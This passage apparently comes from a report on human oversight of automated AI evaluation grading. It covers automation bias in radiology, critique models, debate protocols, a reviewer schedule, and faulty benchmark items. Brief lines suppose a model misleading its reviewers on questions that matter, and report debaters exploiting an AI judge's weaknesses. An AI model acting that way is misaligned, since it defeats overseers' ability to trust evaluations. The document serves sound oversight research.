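| Against the better of the two, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
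| Against the better of the two, creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Likewise, the reviewer who gave the advice a weight of 0.39 ended with an estimate that was better than their first but worse than the advice. A study that compares assisted reviewers only with unassisted ones will therefore make the combination look good even when the AI alone would have been more accurate.

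The accuracy of the combination depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%. To reach 90%, participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, because the pooled results show where combinations did well but not how people chose between their own answer and the AI's.

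Two common remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it report its confidence, had no detectable effect on average on how well people and AI performed together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most review of automated grades. Only three experiments divided a task into parts beforehand and gave each part to the person or the AI. Their average result was positive (0.22) but far from statistically significant.

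The results also varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any single review. All of the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. AI has since become better at many tasks, and human-AI combinations did worst when the AI outperformed its reviewer. But the same people might do better with a current system if its mistakes are easier to recognise.

### Radiologists who underused and overused the same AI

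To find out why human-AI combinations disappoint, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI, a 2019 algorithm, used only the image.

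The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They had seen its past results and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those who answered a later survey thought it was inaccurate. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4.0%.

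Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when it gave high confidence that an abnormality was absent and hurt when the prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were confident that nothing was wrong. 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted which ones would benefit.

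Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people revise a probability. The model uses odds, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Someone who combines evidence correctly multiplies their own odds by a factor that reflects how strongly the AI's prediction points towards the abnormality. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the model allows for people who give either part the wrong weight:

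$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{AI's factor}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have $b$ and $d$ both equal to 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by 8. The correct answer is odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist under-relies on the AI and arrives at about 34%.

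Now suppose the AI is reacting to a shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist has already taken into account. Its prediction adds no new evidence, so the factor should be 1 and the estimate should stay at 20%. Radiologists in the model behave as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, so they still use a factor of 8 and move to 34%. The same person, using the same rule, now over-relies on the AI. Treating overlapping evidence as independent can therefore explain why some assessments got worse, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced its benefit, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

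The model fits the data better than the alternatives tested, but it only describes behaviour, and the radiologists may not have reasoned this way. In practice, it implies that unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction, and few should go to a radiologist who does.

### When the machine is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, directly tested how often reviewers catch wrong advice by choosing which suggestions would be wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

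The last column of the table applies each group's two rates to a set of 40 mammograms with 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall accuracy on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
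| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The very experienced readers rejected 17.7% of the right suggestions ($w$) and gave the right rating for 45.5% of the mammograms with wrong ones ($c$). The second figure was just above the 41% they needed to do better than copying the suggestions. The inexperienced readers needed 47% and managed less than half of that. Experience affected how often readers resisted wrong suggestions much more than how often they agreed with right ones.

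Readers may have given some of those wrong ratings even without a suggestion, so the figures don't measure automation bias alone. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying them directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. The study also set the error rate at 30%. Readers who saw only one wrong suggestion in a hundred might resist it more or less often than these did.

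In another mammography study, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Readers also looked at those cases less often and for less time, which may help explain why they missed more cancers.

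### Doctors with language models

Unlike these systems, language models can generate arguments for a diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine, some of whom could use GPT-4. Access to it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model did well on its own. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data for tasks on which the AI outperformed people.

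More recent trials are less discouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement, and work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or use the model as part of a collaborative procedure. Its own experiment gave physicians spoken suggestions while they questioned a simulated patient, and it also found signs of over-reliance. Better integration may therefore raise average performance without making doctors much better at resisting wrong advice.

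### The same weight in every case

Reviewers who have information that a more accurate algorithm lacks can improve on its verdicts, but only if they depart from its advice in the right cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend not to. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help and sometimes had valuable information that it lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using a nearly constant weight whether or not they had such information. This increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

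The formula for the best weight shows why giving the algorithm the same weight in every case leads to larger errors. Suppose an algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10, while a reviewer's have a standard deviation of 5 on the half of cases where they have private information and 20 on the other half. The best weight on the algorithm is 0.2 with private information and 0.8 without it. The best single weight for all cases is 0.68, which is far too high when the reviewer is well informed and somewhat too low when they aren't. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 7.1 with the two separate weights and 8.2 with the single weight.

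A reviewer's mean weight of advice can therefore look sensible even if they follow the machine too closely in some cases and too little in others. In an AI evaluation, the reviewer might have private information, such as that staff left a file open by mistake or that a tool stopped working during the test. They should almost ignore a grade that doesn't take this into account, but may have no reason to overrule the grader on the next transcript.

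In further experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, showing participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it, reduced prediction error by 25%. Encouraging participants to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information reduced error by 34%. Both interventions direct people's attention to information the algorithm lacks. They may work less well for a language model that grades transcripts, because a list of its inputs doesn't show which parts of a long transcript affected the grade.

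### Applying these findings to AI evaluations

Reviewing automated grades is like reading X-rays with an AI in ways that affect the verdict. The reviewer and the grader see the same transcript, so they can make the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. Reviewers may also have information the grader lacks, and they usually decide after seeing its output. The same team could therefore plausibly rely on the grader both too little and too much.

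These rates probably don't carry over to human review of AI evaluations. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment averaged 2.8 minutes per patient, whereas an agent's transcript can be so long that a reviewer reads only part of it. Today's AI graders may also be much better or worse than the medical systems, depending on the task.

An AI evaluation often depends more on the total score than on individual verdicts, and review can improve the total even when it makes the verdicts less accurate. This can happen when a grader is consistently biased, because the bias adds up in a total while reviewers' random mistakes largely cancel out. In the example with 2,000 transcripts, suppose all 100 of the grader's errors were passes recorded as fails, so the model's score was 5 percentage points too low. The reviewer corrects 50 of them but spoils 57 correct verdicts, turning 28 passes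 into fails and 29 fails into passes. There are now 107 wrong verdicts instead of 100, but the score is only about 2.5 points too low.

The most important difference is that the medical researchers had a correct answer to judge the advice against. Dratsch and colleagues knew which 12 suggestions were wrong because they had chosen them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, likewise controlled whether doctors received error-free or erroneous recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect without a clear standard of correctness. Some evaluation tasks, such as retrieving a flag, have such a standard, but whether a model tried to deceive a user may be a matter of judgement.

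The chest X-ray experiment is closer to this situation. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues averaged five specialists' probability estimates and counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in their results means agreement with that standard. They reached similar conclusions when they constructed the standard in several other ways, and an evaluation team could run the same check.

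Comparing a grader with an imperfect standard can misstate its accuracy. Suppose that a grader is right 95% of the time, a panel of experts is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 86% of transcripts. If reviewers wrongly overturn 3% of the grader's correct verdicts, someone who took 86% as its accuracy would conclude that reviewers must catch 18% of its errors to break even, when they actually need to catch 57%. If the experts saw the grader's verdicts before deciding, they might have adopted some of its mistakes, and the agreement rate could then overstate its accuracy.

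A threshold finding is harder still, because nobody can calculate $a$, $w$ or $c$ from a single decision. An organisation can estimate them for individual transcripts using planted errors or cases with agreed answers, but must then assume that reviewers who do well on those also judge the overall evidence well.

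## Choosing reviewers and deciding what they see first

Anyone setting up a review has to decide who reads the transcripts, what they see before giving a verdict, and how to combine verdicts that differ. Experiments give fairly good reasons to test reviewers on the task itself and to record their verdicts before they see the grader's. The order makes only a small difference to an individual reviewer's accuracy. The main benefit of blind verdicts is that an organisation can combine them.

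### Who reviews, and how many

Domain experts usually start out more accurate, and AI help doesn't fully close the gap. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, AI help raised the accuracy of junior residents (doctors training as specialists) from 75.8% to 78.9% and that of senior residents from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants went from 82.3% to 83.9%, a rise that could be due to chance. The residents with AI were still less accurate than the consultants without it.

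Expertise also has to match the material. In an OpenAI experiment described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid contractors looked for bugs in short programs. Their median self-reported experience with the programming language was five years, and they took about 50 minutes per program. They still missed many bugs that language models caught, partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

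General tests of reasoning are a poor way to find good reviewers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people judge a language model's answers about law, medicine and grammar, and also tested their reasoning. Accuracy correlated with numeracy at 0.25, so numeracy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. The correlation with one test of logic was 0.15, and two other reasoning tests had no detectable relationship with accuracy.

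A better test is a fairly large set of transcripts with agreed answers, similar to the ones the reviewer will read. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 13 and 19 on 20 transcripts, and between 72 and 88 on 100. A short test can therefore identify very weak reviewers but can't rank good ones. None of these experiments compared reviewers chosen by test with reviewers chosen by title. The reason to test is that confidence and job titles predict accuracy poorly. For example, the first answers of self-rated financial experts were only four points better than other people's.

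A mix of reviewers makes sense when transcripts require different kinds of knowledge. A security specialist can tell whether an unfamiliar attack was legitimate, while a generalist who has read hundreds of transcripts may be quicker to notice that a tool stopped working. The two are also less likely to make the same mistakes.

More judgements help only if the reviewers are usually right. If three reviewers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

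Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found something similar when people chose between true and false statements about unfamiliar science. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before people read any arguments and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Carro and colleagues calculated these votes from people's individual answers. Some of these people then discussed their answers in groups for 3 to 10 minutes, but their individual accuracy did not improve: it was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

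Discussion can even do harm. Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three AI judges that all used the same model. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed models showed the opposite pattern. People may behave differently, but collecting written verdicts before reviewers meet takes little effort and preserves the minority view.

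### Blind verdict or machine verdict first

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first tend to move towards it, whether it is right or wrong. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible abnormalities in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's output.

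| Measure | AI output shown first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's flagged abnormalities that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all abnormalities | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer abnormalities only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer abnormalities only) | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

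For the clearer abnormalities, on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least, seeing the AI's output first raised accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. If $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, the two orders are equally accurate when $2p = 4(1-p)$, which gives $p$ = 2/3. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, showing its output first would give 92.6% accuracy, against 91.2% for the other order. These are small differences in a small experiment, and the standard error on the 66% alone is 4 points, but they suggest that having reviewers give a verdict before they see the grader's won't necessarily make them more accurate when the grader is good.

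The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of the cases in which they had initially disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group, so many of their refusals to revise were mistakes. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes other research in which experts who decided first were also less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

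Doctors in a later trial did revise their answers after seeing an AI's analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first. Others worked alone, then pasted in their answers and received the AI's analysis with a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with them. Expert graders gave the doctors who started alone an average of 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% after. The AI-first group averaged 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures).

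The AI-first group did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. It was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case against 688, but this difference was significant only after the researchers removed participants who hadn't followed the procedure.

The summary of disagreements may explain why these doctors were more willing to revise than the radiologists. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same format, doctors with ordinary access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The doctors and the model's instructions also differed between the trials, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the summary.

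The doctors and the AI seem to have influenced each other. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't keep the two steps separate. An automated grader should therefore finish its work before anyone gives it a human verdict. Otherwise, its agreement with the reviewer may just reflect that verdict.

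Other evidence on whether people should decide before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which deciding first brought marginal gains, and an earlier experiment of their own that found no difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyses a similar experiment and concludes that deciding first can improve people's reliance on the AI without necessarily helping them tell when its judgment is better than their own.

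Reviewers who are short of time can still be swayed by AI advice after giving a first verdict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave AI advice a mean weight of 0.51 after making their own assessment, and they appeared to give it more weight under time pressure.

The stronger argument for a blind verdict is that it provides separate evidence. Measures of reliance need it as a starting point, and it can count as an independent vote. The radiologists' 5% revision rate suggests that the organisation should combine the verdicts, rather than leave that to the reviewer who has just committed to an answer.

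### What to show alongside the verdict

A pass or fail label can influence reviewers more than the evidence behind it justifies. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, a red triangle appeared beside any abnormality that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 20% of the abnormalities rated from 55% to 59%, but 48% of those rated from 60% to 65%. The two bands differ little in likelihood, so the triangle probably caused much of the jump. Among radiologists who had decided before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. A grader that displays "fail" at 49 points and "pass" at 50 could influence reviewers in the same way, so they might do better with the score alone.

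Confidence scores help only if they are accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable ones are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems. A reviewer's own confidence may be more useful. Carro and colleagues found that people who read a debate answered correctly 61.3% of the time overall, but 75.0% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of answers reached that level. An organisation could send a transcript to another reader when the first reports low confidence.

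Explanations made no detectable difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. One reason may be that explanations usually describe how the AI reached its answer, while reviewers mostly need to know how often answers of that type are right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* suggests explaining that instead. For an automated grader, this might mean telling reviewers that experts agreed with 97% of its "correct" grades but only 60% of its "partially correct" ones. Ibrahim and colleagues describe another option, in which the system explains alternative answers when its confidence is low and only its preferred answer when confidence is high.

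Forced reflection, often called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice. They may have to decide first, request the advice or wait while a deliberately slow program loads. Fogliato and colleagues report that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern among the radiologists. They also report that making people request advice or wait for it has improved performance and reduced reliance, but takes extra time. Such designs may suit some reviewers better than others. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence from Buçinca and colleagues that people who are less inclined to effortful thinking are more likely to over-rely on AI.

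Reducing reliance on the grader is useful only if reviewers were relying on it too much. Confident specialists may rely on it too little. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, withholding advice on some items made self-rated experts more receptive to it.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's output can also make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* for imperfect forecasting algorithms, even when people could make only slight changes. For a numerical score, an organisation could let reviewers move the grader's figure by up to 5 points, which would limit the damage from a bad adjustment. A small limit makes less sense when the agent found the answer in a file left open by mistake, because the grade should then change from a full pass to a fail.

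McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a machine-written list of bugs to edit. The contractors often kept or deleted items but less often added any. Reviewers who edit a grader's report may therefore be good at removing its false claims but poor at noticing what the report left out.

### How a critique model works

Sometimes reviewers can't check the work unaided, because it is too long or too technical. A critique model reads a task and an answer and lists possible faults in the answer, each attached to a quoted passage. The reviewer then has specific claims to check. McAleese and colleagues trained one called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to find bugs in computer code. The training had five steps:

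1. Contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. A language model wrote several critiques of each program.
3. Contractors rated the critiques on whether they caught the inserted bug, omitted other serious faults or invented any, and on their overall quality.
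4. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the contractors' quality rankings.
5. They adjusted the critic by reinforcement learning, so that it wrote critiques to which the reward model gave higher scores.

The inserted bugs matter because contractors can easily overlook a bug that a critique also misses. If they know where a bug is, they can tell which critiques found it.

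When CriticGPT reviews a program, a search procedure makes it write 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique quotes and $\lambda$ sets how much to favour longer lists. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes 3 passages, and another scores 1.6 and quotes 5. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the procedure chooses the shorter critique (2.3 against 2.1), and with $\lambda$ = 0.3 it chooses the longer one (3.1 against 2.9). Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more trivial complaints and invented faults. McAleese and colleagues didn't establish the best balance.

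Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it invented faults far more often. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented faults, which is consistent with their edits being mostly deletions.

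In another test, CriticGPT examined answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three-quarters of the problems it reported didn't lead to a much lower rating.

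CriticGPT is old by the standards of AI, and the programs it reviewed were short. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a 2026 article, describes two later tests on scientific papers. In one, 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review.

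The other, from 2025, used 91 errors that the papers' authors had confirmed. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of the faults any model reported were among the 91. A reviewer would have had to read about 15 other reported faults for each confirmed error. Some of those faults may have been real, and newer models may do better. But a critic can write a better review than a person and still miss most of the errors, so reviewers shouldn't take an empty list to mean that there are none.

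### How debate works

A critique model gives the reviewer one account of what is wrong. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, partly because they hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. For a disputed transcript, one model might argue that the agent broke into a computer through its own skill, and the other that it used a password staff had left in a file. Each model quotes the transcript and answers the other over several rounds before the judge decides. If developers use debate for training, they reward the model that wins.

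Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which they assign to argue for the correct answer about half the time and for a wrong answer otherwise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with such an adviser than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in early experiments when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but short debates without full access to the text did not improve accuracy.

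In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 68 judges with strong prior beliefs, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, both using GPT-4o with access to references. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. Debate had a clear advantage for judges who accepted the consensus, but its advantage for the sceptics could be due to chance.

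The single adviser's arguments for wrong answers were persuasive. Only 49.3% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued against it, and 18.9% of those who started with a wrong answer corrected it when the adviser supported it. Among judges who accepted the consensus, judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

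These results depend on the adviser being wrong about half the time, which is much worse than most automated graders. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions in which the adviser was right and 37% of those in which it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser that was right with probability $p$, their accuracy would be

$$0.84p + 0.37(1-p)$$

This reaches debate's 70% accuracy when $p$ is about 0.7. Copying the adviser would then also be right 70% of the time, and copying a better adviser would beat the debate. But copying isn't oversight, because nobody knows how accurate a model is on questions that people can't check, and a model trying to mislead its reviewers might give wrong answers only on the questions that matter.

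Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic case. They told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always right, and chose questions so that it was right on exactly three of the four each person saw. Participants answered, questioned the model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model's answers.

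Half of the participants also read machine-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model, which resembles a debate with one turn each. Reading the arguments produced no significant overall gain. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate when the model was wrong. But their probability estimates were worse, with a mean Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for the others. In a second study, participants became more confident in a model's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

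In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which had 507 participants across all conditions, the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, argued over claims about topics such as supersonic aircraft in three turns of up to 100 words each. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but did not change significantly among those who read a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

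The result also supports debate when judges start out misinformed and debaters have no privileged source. But the debate group started about 10 points lower, so the 16-point rise overstates its advantage. The final scores differ by about 9 points, and 57.6% is not far above guessing.

AI judges can't simply replace people here. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained against an AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses. For human reviewers, the evidence supports using debate on disputed cases they can't settle themselves, but gives little reason to use it on cases they can read and judge directly.

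### A schedule for 200 transcripts

Suppose an organisation must pass or fail each of 200 transcripts. It has an automated grader and two reviewers, a security specialist and a generalist. The grader is right 90% of the time and each reviewer 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The grader finishes first, and a coordinator who does no reviewing hides its verdicts from the reviewers.

| Stage | Transcripts | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
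|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying test | 100 others with agreed answers | Transcript and grading guidance | Verdict and confidence |
| First blind reading | 100 for each reviewer | Transcript and grading guidance | Verdict, confidence and the passage that decided it |
| Second blind reading | 44 disputed and 26 undisputed, mixed together | The same, with no sign of which are disputed | The same |
| Reveal | The 44 disputed | All three verdicts and the passages behind them | Any factual correction, with a quotation |

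After the first reading, the coordinator compares each reviewer's verdict with the grader's. They agree on 156 transcripts and disagree on 44. Of those 44, the grader is right on 27 and the reviewer on 17.

The organisation could now show reviewers the grader's verdicts and let them reconsider. If they revised as rarely as the veterinary radiologists, they would change about two of the 44 verdicts. At most 172 of the 200 would then be right, fewer than the 180 the grader gets right alone.

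In this schedule, the other reviewer reads the 44 disputed transcripts blind and the majority decides. That reviewer is right on about 37 of them. Adding the 153 correct verdicts on the 156 undisputed transcripts gives about 190 correct out of 200, or 95%. Having both reviewers read everything would give the same majority verdicts, since two matching votes already settle a transcript, but it would take 400 readings instead of 270.

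The 26 undisputed transcripts stop the second reader from assuming that every transcript in the batch is contentious. They are also a limited check on mistakes that the grader and the first reviewer share. Only three of the 156 transcripts contain such a mistake, so a random 26 would include at least one only about 42% of the time. If ambiguous guidance misled everyone, there would be more shared mistakes, and the second reader would probably repeat them.

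The reveal comes last so that it can't influence any vote. The majority verdict stands unless someone quotes a passage that settles the matter, such as the line where the agent opens the file that staff left behind. If both reviewers reported low confidence, the coordinator can add a debate. Rahman and colleagues' judges took about 11 minutes per task, so debating all 44 disputed transcripts would take one judge about eight hours.

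A critique model can search the undisputed transcripts for faults that everyone missed. The coordinator should first try it on perhaps 20 of them and count how many of the faults it reports are real, because a critic as imprecise as those in the 2025 test on scientific papers would waste the reviewers' time on false reports.

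## Checking test items and automated graders against human labels

The schedule for 200 transcripts depends on sound questions and grading guidance. If either is flawed, the grader and both reviewers can reach the same wrong verdict. An organisation should therefore check its test items first. It can then compare the automated grader's verdicts with human labels, which are people's verdicts on a sample of the same answers.

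### Faults in items that experts had approved

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems. In each one, a model has to fix a reported fault in open-source software, and a program grades the fix by running tests on it. The problems come from an older set in which some tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from that set to filter out those with faulty tests, and it kept 500.

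By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the problems were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that it didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails.

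People found these faults by reviewing problems that the models repeatedly failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but it is a share of the problems the engineers reviewed, which were only those that o3 often failed. The faulty problems they found make up about 16% of the 500, and the full benchmark may contain more.

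Faulty items can also reveal when a score is too high, because passing an item that should be impossible is a sign that the model saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning used information from its training about a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. Programs had collected its tasks from the history of software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each of those 286 several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers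 reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the machine's analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the other 445 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post about an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That figure leaves out tests so lenient that incomplete work passes. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher, so AI agents may be worse at noticing this fault.

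The third case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. A month later it released a corrected version. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

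*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a reader had earlier found that FrontierMath's first public example problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author confirmed the mistake, which apparently nobody else had reported.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores are higher on the corrected version, but the models rank in a similar order. Using the old version to choose between two models would therefore have done little harm. The errors matter more when judging whether a model has reached a threshold, because that depends on the score itself. If errors in 42% of items make right answers count as wrong, a model that can solve 60% of the problems scores only about 35%.

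### Where to look for faulty items

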